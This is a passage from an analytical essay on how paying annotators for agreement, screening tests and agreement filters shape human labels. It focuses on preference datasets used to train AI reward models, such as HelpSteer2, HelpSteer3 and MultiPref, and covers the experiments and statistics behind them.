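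Agreement payments work better for rating scales. Waggoner and Chen prove that when players estimate an average and their reward falls with the square of the distance between their answers, repeated reasoning about each other leads them to the answer that common knowledge supports. Under this rule, an annotator's best answer is the average answer they expect from a peer. This gives a sensible estimate of the number of cells in a microscope image, but an annotator who would rate a post's offensiveness 5 out of 5 earns the most by reporting 3 if they expect peers to average 3.

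### How far the assumptions hold

All of this assumes that annotators know they earn more by matching one another. ESP game players know this because matching is the object of the game, and workers offered a bonus for agreement can read about it in the instructions. But workers seldom know that an agreement filter is in use, and those who only suspect hidden gold questions have a reason to guess the requester's answer rather than the majority's.

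The calculations also assume that annotators can predict one another. Elmalech and Grosz doubt that workers have enough information to do this in many tasks. Their objection is to the payment rule that Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), which asks people to estimate how the whole population will answer. Output agreement requires much less, since an annotator only needs to know which of two answers is more common. This often takes less effort than forming an opinion. A program could predict common answers in the ESP game without seeing the pictures, and Keynes thought that guessing the crowd's view of an investment took less intelligence than judging its long-term value. But prediction is hard on an item with no obvious clue, and the first row of the table then applies.

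Finally, the rule treats annotators as if they cared only about money. Suppose that giving an honest answer is worth *h* to an annotator who prefers B. The annotator will then report B as long as

*h* ≥ *b*(2*q* − 1).

With a ten-cent bonus, someone who starts at 0.8 would have to value honesty at about one cent per answer, and someone certain of being in a 30% minority would have to value it at four cents. One cent is roughly what a worker earns in 15 seconds at the median Mechanical Turk wage that Kummerfeld cites, $2.54 an hour. Many people would give that up to avoid lying, particularly on a question that matters to them, but fewer would do so on every item of a long job that asks which of two summaries reads better.

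Elmalech and Grosz also object that people are not the perfect maximisers that such models assume, and their own experiment supports this. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents to look at 20 pictures of artificial grass and choose the most natural-looking, in groups of about 50. Some workers had to promise aloud to follow the instructions, or listen to a recording that committed them to do so. Significantly more people in these groups completed the task properly than in the two comparison groups, although the pay was the same. Ticking a box to make the promise had no significant effect. The experiment tested whether workers were diligent rather than whether they answered sincerely, and nobody was paid for matching other workers' answers. But if a spoken promise can persuade workers to look at the pictures when they could have clicked at random, some of them probably also care whether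 their answers are true.

### A bonus for each match and a threshold for staying

Many requesters don't pay for matches but remove annotators whose match rate falls below a cut-off, which pushes annotators in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues show that when honesty gives the best chance of matching on each item, it also gives the best chance of reaching any cut-off. By the same logic, when A is more likely to match than B, reporting A can only help an annotator stay on the project.

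The size of the incentive differs between a cut-off and a bonus for each match, because under a cut-off most matches don't change whether the worker passes. In Toloka's sample settings, a worker needs 65% over ten answers, or seven matches, so one contested answer affects the result only if exactly six of the other nine match. The table compares a cut-off with a ten-cent bonus for each match, assuming that staying on the project is worth $1 to the annotator, the same as ten bonuses. In each case, five people answer every item, the pool is split 70/30 on the contested item, and the annotator prefers B.

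| Chance that each of the other nine answers matches | Gain from reporting A, with the bonus | Gain from reporting A, with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.7 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 83% | 5.7 cents | 7.7 cents |
| 59% | 5.7 cents | 13.8 cents |
| 35% | 5.7 cents | 2.4 cents |

Under the cut-off, an annotator who seldom disagrees with the majority can dissent with almost no risk, whereas under the bonus, annotators lose the same amount for every honest minority judgment. The cut-off puts the most pressure on people who disagree often enough to be near it but not so often that they are bound to fail. In the earlier majority-vote example, an honest annotator from the smaller group matched the majority 83% of the time when 20% of items were contested and 59% of the time when 60% were.

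With a cut-off, the pressure to conform also weakens as an annotator conforms more. In the job with 60% contested items, an annotator from the smaller group who always answers honestly has a 64% chance of scoring below the cut-off on ten answers. Reporting A on a random half of the contested items lowers that chance to about 20%. Reporting A on the other half too would lower it to less than 1%, a much smaller improvement. An annotator might therefore conform on the items that matter least to them and answer the rest honestly. A bonus, by contrast, keeps rewarding further matches however often the annotator has already matched.

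Zhang and colleagues note that rewarding workers for passing a threshold is often cheaper and more flexible for requesters than payments that rise steadily with the score. In theory, the requester's best payment rule can itself be a threshold that just compensates workers for their effort, according to *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021). But a threshold can undo the corrections in more sophisticated payment rules, because honest answers may earn the highest average score without having the best chance of passing.

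The two schemes also lose minority judgments in different ways. An annotator who ignores a bonus and keeps reporting B earns less, but every B stays in the dataset unless a majority vote overrides it. Under a cut-off, an annotator who keeps reporting B may be removed, and someone else will then answer the remaining items.

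## Experiments on paying annotators to match others

Paying annotators to match one another can change their answers in two ways. Some may work harder, since careful readers are more likely than random clickers to match other careful readers. Others may replace their own answer with the one they expect others to give. When a question has a correct answer, both changes tend to raise accuracy, so an experiment on a factual task can show that agreement pay improves the data without showing which change caused the improvement.

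Suppose a fifth of the annotators in a pool choose at random between two answers, A and B. On a factual question, the others choose A, the correct answer, 95% of the time. On a contested question, 70% of the others prefer A and 30% prefer B. The requester then adds a bonus for matching other annotators.

| How annotators behave | Correct answers on the factual question | Answers of B on the contested question |
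|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, a fifth click at random | 86% | 34% |
| Bonus, everyone becomes careful and stays honest | 95% | 30% |
| Bonus, nobody becomes more careful, but half of those about to answer B switch to A | 93% | 17% |
| Bonus, everyone becomes careful, and half of those who favour B report A | 97.5% | 15% |

Accuracy on the factual question rises about as much when annotators only guess the common answer (to 93%) as when they only work harder (to 95%). The chance that two annotators agree on the contested question also rises in every case, from 55% to 58%, 72% and about 75%. A researcher can use B's share of the answers to tell the cases apart, but only if they already know that 30% of careful annotators prefer B.

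### Tasks with a correct answer

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results of two experiments. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had workers classify the content of a website and compared many incentive schemes, including penalties for disagreeing with other workers. Schemes based on agreement worked best, and Shaw and colleagues concluded that workers became more objective by thinking about how others would respond. Huang and Fu (2013) had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid a bonus if a worker's count matched that of one randomly chosen peer. This bonus improved accuracy more than checking against a gold standard did.

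Faltings and colleagues add that the possible answers in these tasks were about equally likely, so workers had no common answer to default to. Counting the nouns was about the best way to match a stranger's count. The gains probably came from greater effort, and neither task gave workers much opportunity to conform.

Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose?*, used a task in which workers sometimes had to guess. For each of five photos of the inside of a building, workers dragged a pin to the spot on a floor plan where they thought the photographer had stood. The first photo contained four landmarks that also appeared on the plan, and the hardest contained none. The researchers randomly assigned 103 Mechanical Turk workers to two groups. They told 50 workers that their pay depended on how close their pins were to the actual location, and 53 that it depended on how close their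 pins were to the majority of other workers' pins. After the researchers excluded workers who put pins outside the building or gave almost the same answer five times, 41 and 43 remained in the two groups, respectively.

The workers paid for matching the majority were more accurate (paired t-test, t(4) = 8.29, p < 0.001). They also placed their pins closer together. When Rao and colleagues grouped the pins on each photo into clusters, the average distance within a cluster was about 16% smaller under the majority scheme. The small p-value for accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test compares five photos, not 84 people. The same workers placed pins on every photo, so if one group had by chance included a few more careful people, it would probably have been ahead on all five.

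Rao and colleagues could not say what caused the gain. They thought the majority scheme might have discouraged spammers or led workers to think about what others would choose. The share of workers discarded doesn't support the first explanation. It was 18% in one group and 19% in the other, although workers who quit before finishing aren't counted.

The photo without landmarks hints at the second. It showed a sign at the end of a corridor pointing toward the exit, but many workers assumed the exit was at the sign and placed their pins there. This wrong spot drew the largest cluster in both groups, and a larger share of the workers paid for matching the majority chose it. Rao and colleagues suggest that those workers expected others to notice the sign. But a worker who looked harder would also have been more likely to spot the sign and misread it, so even here greater effort could explain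 the difference. The researchers report no separate test of it either.

### A false hint about the answer

To test whether a wrong hint would bias answers, Faltings and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a picture of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that the average in earlier data was 60 devices per image, others read that it was 34, and others got no hint. They ran about 100 tasks for each combination of hint and payment, and dropped answers from anyone who had already worked on the same picture.

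The table gives the error under three payment rules, measured as the difference between the group's average count and 34. Under the matching rule, a worker earned one cent, plus four cents if their count was within one of another worker's.

| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat five cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat one cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| One cent plus four for matching | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |

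The false hint raised the error from 1.07 to 5.63 under the five-cent flat rate (p = 0.027) and from 0.35 to 3.34 under the matching rule (p = 0.055, just short of the usual standard for significance).

The error was smaller under the matching rule than under the five-cent flat rate, though not significantly so (p = 0.13). If workers had used the hint to predict one another, pay for matching should have increased the error by pulling the average closer to 60. The result isn't much evidence in favour of matching pay, though, because workers who got a flat one cent had a smaller error still. The two flat-rate groups, which differed only in their fee, had the largest gap in error. Some of this variation could have arisen because Faltings and colleagues posted one treatment at a time, in a morning and an evening batch, so different people may have been online for different treatments.

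The strongest result, an error reduced to 0.80, came from a corrected rule that paid more for matches far from the expected answer. The rule was designed to reward workers for departing from a known bias. Ordinary pay for matching didn't reduce the error as much.

The experiment is still a weak test of conformity on contested items. The hint described an average over earlier images, so a worker who had counted 34 devices had good reason to expect that others who counted would also get about 34. An annotator who knows that most people prefer the longer of two chatbot replies can't expect the same agreement, because reading the replies carefully won't change what the others prefer. The error measure also doesn't show how individuals answered. An error of 3.34 could arise if one worker in eight reported 60 and the rest were right on average, or if everybody counted about three devices too many.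 Under flat pay, the answers moved toward 60 without clustering there, which looks more like the hint shifting people's own estimates than like people copying it.

### Handing out the private answers

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score each person's report against other people's reports. The experiment gave participants their information directly, so what they knew didn't depend on their effort. Groups of three or four Mechanical Turk workers played an online Halloween game for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the software chose one of two houses at random. M&M's made up 20% of the candy at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest was gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy, then claimed to have received M&M's or gummy bears, and earned a reward that depended on everyone's claims.

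The researchers knew which candy each player had, so they could identify every false report. Looking at a candy takes no effort, so the payment rule could not have made players more careful, and any change in their reports had to come from what they chose to say.

One version of the game was plain output agreement. A claim paid $1.50 if it matched that of one randomly chosen player and $0.10 if it didn't. Players received their average over all rounds, plus a dollar for taking part. If everyone else is honest, a player with M&M's has a 59% chance of matching by telling the truth, and a player with gummy bears has a 66% chance, so honesty is the best response. Players who all told the truth would average $0.98, but if they all claimed gummy bears in every round, they would earn $1.50 each.

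In 36% of the 104 games, the players ended up doing that, reaching the kind of equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen call uninformative. Gummy bears made up 55% of the candies, and in an exit survey players said they had deliberately settled on the more common candy. Fewer than 4% of the games ended with all players telling the truth, even though telling the truth gave each of them the best chance of matching an honest partner.

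Players found the profitable answer more easily when a match on M&M's paid $1.50 and a match on gummy bears paid $1.20. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 15% of players told the truth throughout.

Gao and colleagues then tried rules that made it unprofitable for all players to give the same answer. Under one of them, unanimous claims earned $0.15 each, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of those games settled on a unanimous answer, but none settled on honesty. 16% of players were truthful throughout, and many of the others seem to have experimented without finding a strategy.

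A comparison group of 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them reported truthfully in every round, although they earned nothing extra for it. Gao and colleagues suggest that telling the truth was the easiest thing to do.

This is the best evidence that paying people to match can make them report something other than what they privately know, but several features of the game probably made lying more common than it would be in an annotation job. Players saw a summary of the other players' claims after each round, which helped them coordinate, whereas annotators rarely see how others answered. The instructions presented a false claim as acceptable and replaced the requester with a clown who could not check the claims, whereas workers normally associate false answers with rejection. Players on flat pay had no bonus for matching and also couldn't see other people's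 claims, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. Faltings and colleagues object that a repeated game is far from normal crowdwork, where the task takes real effort.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honest reporting takes participants no more effort than strategic reporting, and may be better suited to tasks where honest reporting takes much more. Comparing two long chatbot replies is such a task, since an honest answer requires reading both. A bonus for matching other annotators might get people to read both replies, or it might only lead them to choose by length.

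### Subjective labels and choices between AI responses

Few researchers have tested paying annotators to agree with one another on matters of judgment. An early experiment by Harris (2011) was similar but paid workers to agree with an expert instead of their peers. Mechanical Turk workers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well job applications fitted a job description. Some earned a reward for agreeing with an experienced human-resources expert, and others faced a penalty for disagreeing. According to Faltings and colleagues, these incentives significantly improved accuracy, and bonuses worked best. However, accuracy meant agreement with the expert, so workers could have improved either by reading the applications more carefully or by guessing what a recruiter would like.

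The closest test on preference data, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), also checks annotators against known answers. It analyses a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test on gold questions. In the experiment, 90 annotators on Prolific chose between AI responses. In some jobs the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model was very confident of the answer, and in others they were pairs with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The researchers split annotators into those who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining pairs. The gap was wider with the ordinary-looking gold questions, so these better identified annotators who did well on the rest of the job.

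"Well" again means in agreement with labels others had already given. Annotators who agree with the consensus on clear pairs may also agree with it on the rest, either because they read carefully or because they share the tastes of the people who formed it. Liu and colleagues did not pay anyone for matching peers or ask annotators for a private opinion to compare with the submitted one.

Their model of annotators would not reveal conformity either. In one version, an annotator is attentive with probability θ and otherwise clicks at random. On a pair where 70% of people prefer A, the probability of answering A is then

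0.7θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 + 0.2θ.

If an annotator sees many such pairs and always reports A because most people prefer it, the estimate of θ rises to its maximum of 1, since every A makes a higher θ more likely. The annotator then appears fully committed. An annotator who reads every pair and sincerely prefers B each time gets an estimate of 0, the same as someone who never reads any. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using gold questions with near-certain answers, and they warn that differences of opinion would otherwise distort the estimate. The model accounts for carelessness and sincerity but not for a careful annotator who reports what others think.

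Performance pay doesn't always increase effort, even where a correct answer exists. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked and corrected labels that an AI system had suggested. Paying the top performers extra made no meaningful difference to quality. Annotators showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than the suggested labels contained, which saved them work. If agreement pay fails to increase effort on tasks like this, it creates pressure to conform without the extra effort that was supposed to justify it. Screening and training may be better ways to improve accuracy, at least for some jobs. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* reports a large controlled experiment on sorting text into categories, in which both could outperform a payment scheme based on Prelec's truth serum.

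More recently, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to evaluating and training language models rather than paying people, so their work offers little evidence about how human annotators respond to bonuses.

No published study appears to have compared annotators' private judgments of pairs of AI responses with the choices they report when their pay depends on agreement. That comparison would settle whether agreement pay makes annotators hide minority preferences about chatbot answers. Without it, claims on either side rest on incentive theory, workers' accounts and experiments on other tasks.

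### A design that separates effort from conformity

Running such an experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could randomly assign annotators to flat pay or to a bonus for matching a peer, and ask both groups which of two responses they personally prefer. The researcher should reveal the bonus only after people have accepted the job, as Rao and colleagues suggest, so that it doesn't affect who takes it. The researcher should also count how many people leave each group.

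The experiment would use contested pairs to measure the shift in answers. If 30% of annotators choose B on a pair under flat pay and 15% do under the bonus, about 120 annotators per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a few times the size of the groups in the map experiment. A small change in effort would be harder to detect. In the table at the start of this section, effort alone moved B's share from 34% to 30%, and detecting a difference that small would take more than 2,000 annotators per group.

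Researchers could ask a third group to predict which response most people would prefer, as Toledo and colleagues did with pairs of arguments. This group's answers would show what complete conformity looks like and how well annotators can guess the majority. If 5% of the group predicted B, while 30% of annotators on flat pay and 15% of those offered the bonus chose it, the bonus would have moved answers 60% of the way from stated preference to predicted consensus.

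To measure effort, the researcher needs pairs whose correct answer is not the expected one. For example, the longer and more polished reply might contain an arithmetic mistake that makes it clearly worse. Annotators who work harder will more often find the mistake and choose the shorter reply, while those who expect others to fall for the longer reply will more often choose that one. Ordinary factual pairs can't be used to measure effort, because a worker who has stopped reading and follows the crowd will usually get them right.

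The researcher could instead ask each annotator for a private judgment first and a paid report afterwards, which would show who changed their answers as well as how the totals moved. But people like to appear consistent, so they might be reluctant to contradict a preference they had just stated, and the experiment would then understate conformity. Annotators who doubt that the first answer is private might conform both times. Randomly assigning annotators to separate groups avoids both problems, although it can't identify who switched.

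## Screening and filtering in preference datasets for language models

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence about preference datasets comes from developers, several of whom have published their rules for selecting annotators and answers. Developers can use agreement to test applicants, check work in progress, remove annotators, discard single answers or reduce the remaining answers to one label. These rules show which answers are removed after annotators give them, but not whether annotators changed their answers beforehand.

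### Admission tests scored against the developer's answers

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers screen annotators by how well they agree with one another and with experts, and keep those who agree closely with the experts. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward model's scores.) In early tests at OpenAI and Meta, the experts were company staff.

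*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses by overall quality and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also named the topics or cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech, because OpenAI wanted a team that would notice harm to different groups. OpenAI's researchers did the same flagging and ranking tasks and looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on each. They treated this as a soft cutoff and used their judgment to make the final choice.

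A 75% agreement cutoff is demanding for rankings of overall quality. The contractors OpenAI hired agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed about 73% of the time. If the test was about as hard as those tasks, a researcher could easily have failed a version marked by a colleague.

OpenAI also hired a second group of workers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3. The test therefore doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team or changed the main result. But these averages could hide a minority that consistently dissents and that such a test would tend to exclude.

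Meta's test for *Llama 2* (2023) was stricter. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in one part and match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions in another. The table shows a candidate's chance of passing the preference part, assuming independent answers.

| How often the candidate shares the team's preference | Chance of matching on at least 27 of 31 |
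|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 73% | 5% |

A candidate who agreed with Meta's team only as often as OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another would almost certainly have failed Meta's test. Either Meta chose questions with much clearer answers, or it turned away most candidates. The failure rate would show which explanation is right.

Annotators for Nvidia's first dataset of this kind, *HelpSteer* (2023), took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Nvidia's later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added requirements unrelated to agreement. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming questions, or fluency in the language concerned. These requirements also narrow the pool, but programmers who disagree about what makes code good can still meet them.

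### Agreeing on standards before the work starts

Developers can also make annotators' judgments more alike before labeling begins. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled themselves. They noted that many of their questions had no clear right answer, and that low agreement made Scale's quality control harder.

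*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, describes a more direct method. Five professional annotators rated videos for motion, visual quality and match to the prompt. They first rated 200 pairs independently, then met "to unify their subjective standards", and repeated this until their agreement stabilised. They went on to build a dataset of 64,390 pairs.

These meetings took place before the main work and dealt with standards, whereas the raters at GlobalLogic met to settle individual ratings. The effect on a minority opinion can be the same. If four annotators like fast camera movement and one doesn't, the one who doesn't learns to rate it highly. The researchers measured agreement afterwards on 1,000 pairs and called it substantial, but it partly reflected how well five people had learned a common standard. A common standard is useful for judging errors such as distorted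 hands or a missing object that the prompt asked for, but on matters of taste it leaves the developer with five ratings that express the same opinion.

### How HelpSteer2 removed annotators and answers

*Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that developers commonly retrain the annotator or filter out the data when annotations fall below a quality threshold. It adds that preference data often has no correct answers to measure quality against.

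Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, give an unusually full account of filtering. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, rated pairs of responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The process had several stages:

1. Three annotators rated each sample.
2. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it.
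3. Nvidia kept only the three annotations that agreed most closely.
4. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the vendor removed annotations from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.
5. Nvidia dropped a sample if the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points.

The last step removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, Nvidia and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations. The average sample had received 3.41 annotations, so keeping three of them and then dropping a tenth of the samples would exclude only about a fifth of the annotations. The other exclusions must have happened at earlier stages, for instance in the reviews and the removal of annotators. The paper doesn't break them down or give the level of agreement below which an annotator's work was removed.

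Agreement rose sharply. The table gives weighted kappas, which penalise large differences more than small ones.

| | First annotations | After improvements | After dropping samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Between the first and second columns, Nvidia filtered annotators and answers and also clarified the guidelines, for example by explaining how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The clearer guidelines probably account for some of the gain, but the published kappas can't show how much. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and say they chose the two-point limit to balance the amount of data against its noise.

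### How three-to-two becomes unanimous

HelpSteer3 applied similar rules to more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people compared each pair of responses, rating one "slightly better" (1 point), "better" (2) or "much better" (3) than the other. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most closely. They then dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important.

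Suppose that 70% of careful annotators find response A better and 30% find B better, and that the two groups' scores are four points apart. If three people judge the pair, it is kept only when all three agree, so most such pairs are discarded and nearly all the rest are labeled A, as with unanimous answers under SimplePlurality. If five people judge it, at least three must agree, so the pair is always kept and the three remaining scores are always identical. A wins 84% of the time, as in a majority vote of five. But in 44% of cases the vote was three to two, and the rule drops the two minority scores, so the annotators appear unanimous.

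The filter removes the two outvoted answers before the developer calculates agreement, so HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 describes only the answers that remained. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute their high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering itself.

Mild disagreement can also be left out of training. If two of three annotators find A slightly better and the third finds B slightly better, the scores are only two points apart, so the pair is kept. But their average rounds to zero, which makes the pair a tie. Nvidia released the ties but didn't train reward models on them.

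Other developers discard the whole item when annotators disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus, and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. It had a better reason than most to do this, because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, judged each comparison against a written criterion and so could be wrong in a way that someone stating a preference can't. It had already removed another 23% of samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific.

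Developers can also keep all annotators and estimate how reliable each one is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) did this for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. On MultiPref, most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.646. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so removing everyone below 0.4 would mostly have excluded annotators whose reliability was uncertain.

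*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether annotators fall into two clear groups by measuring how much each person's answers varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no gap between good and bad annotators that might justify a cutoff. Any cutoff would therefore separate people who are nearly alike.

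### How much of the disagreement is real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined what such filters discard. They obtained the individual answers behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 samples that Nvidia had dropped. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

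The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table gives the main ones. A pair could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
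| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" and not from annotators' mistakes. The list partly supports this, since careful readers can easily differ on length and format, which appear far more often than errors. The last row covers pairs in which a response contained an error that some annotators missed or thought less serious than others did, so even that row isn't a count of careless annotators.

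But the researchers inferred the causes from the pairs. An annotator who clicked at random on a long reply and a short one would produce a disagreement that appears to be about length. The samples were also small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each, with only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). If 12 of 50 pairs involve an error, the true share could plausibly be between about 14% and 37%.

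Annotators' occasional mistakes also produce disagreement on pairs with an obvious winner. If each annotator erred 5% of the time, there would be disagreement on 19% of such pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair. Some of the 39% is surely due to such mistakes, but the error rate would have to be much higher to explain all of it. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that disagreement in preference data is only noise, but not to estimate reliably how much of it is noise.

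### What a reward model does with a contested pair

The usual reward model, known as Bradley-Terry, gives each response a single score, *r*, and predicts the chance that a person prefers A to B from the gap between the scores:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

If the model learns that 70% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If it learns from majority votes of five, or from the three closest answers in the example above, A wins 84% of the time and the gap is about 1.64, nearly twice as large.

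That gap then affects the language model's behaviour. Developers commonly train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty with weight β for drifting from its starting behaviour. In the simplest case, the optimal model's odds of giving A over B are its initial odds multiplied by *e*^((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)/β). Suppose the model first gives A and B equally often and β is 0.5. It ends up giving A 84% of the time with the accurate gap and 96% of the time with the gap learned from majority votes. A smaller β pushes both figures toward 100%. Even an accurate reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that the language model will give B 30% of the time, matching the share who prefer it, but filtering and voting make B rarer still.

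Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models recognise contested pairs. They trained several reward models on each dataset, all starting from the same small language model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct). They then evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model treats a randomly chosen contested pair as closer than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicts.

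| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every answer | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing at identifying which pairs people had disagreed on. Two large published reward models also did worse than guessing, scoring 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. Keeping every answer made the models less confident in general but no better at identifying these pairs. The third model identified them better because it predicts a spread as well as an average for each response, and it was otherwise as accurate as the others. Its detection score of about 0.6 is still modest. Developers who want to represent disagreement need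 to keep individual answers and also train a model that can use them.

Contested pairs also distort tests of finished models. Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such a judge named a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators disagreed over whether to refuse a request, the judge favoured the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

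They then used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. In 21 of them, the models disagreed about whether to comply, and the judge always preferred the compliant answer. A developer with a consistent policy of refusing doubtful requests would lose points for following it. The researchers propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks. Those benchmarks would then stop penalising a defensible policy, but they would also no longer measure how models handle the questions that divide people most.

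### How far the developers' case reaches

Developers have good reasons to want consistent answers. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who always followed personal priorities would have gone against the instructions for at least one of the two datasets. A company that has decided how its model should treat requests about weapons also needs annotators to apply that decision even if they disagree with it.

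Noisy labels also harm models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, starting from the same base model, and scored each model on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is marked as better. The model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the marked response 88.8% of the time. The figure was 79.1% for Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers, and 73.9% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. It was 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had only one annotator per response, although that dataset contained about 37,000 samples, compared with 21,000 in HelpSteer2.

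This comparison can't show that the filters were responsible, because HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and took its responses from stronger models. Because every RewardBench item has a marked winner, a reward model that captured no minority preferences could still get a perfect score.

An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to isolating what annotators contribute. The same people labelled three similar batches of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Guidelines and notes on what each task required increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and advanced language models for checking increased it to 3.2. Better information improved the labels without the researchers having to dismiss dissenters. On contested pairs, though, annotators who consult the same language model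 may pick up its opinions along with its facts. HelpSteer3 prohibited annotators from using language models and encouraged web searches instead.

The developers' argument is therefore strongest for accuracy, which matters a lot in this data. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, while verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06. Wang, Dong and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that length didn't sway annotators. The low correlation could also arise if some annotators liked long replies and others liked short ones, so that their preferences cancelled out. That would fit the finding that length was the most common cause of disagreement in the same dataset.

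Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators disagreed, and found that errors in a response contributed to about a quarter of the disagreements. Better fact-checking could settle many of these, and guidelines could settle many of the 22% that involved an unclear prompt. A rule about length could also produce agreement, but the developer would then be choosing a style instead of learning which one people prefer. Toloka's advice against majority votes on questions of taste applies to pairs that differ in style, even though they are in the same batch as pairs with a factual answer.

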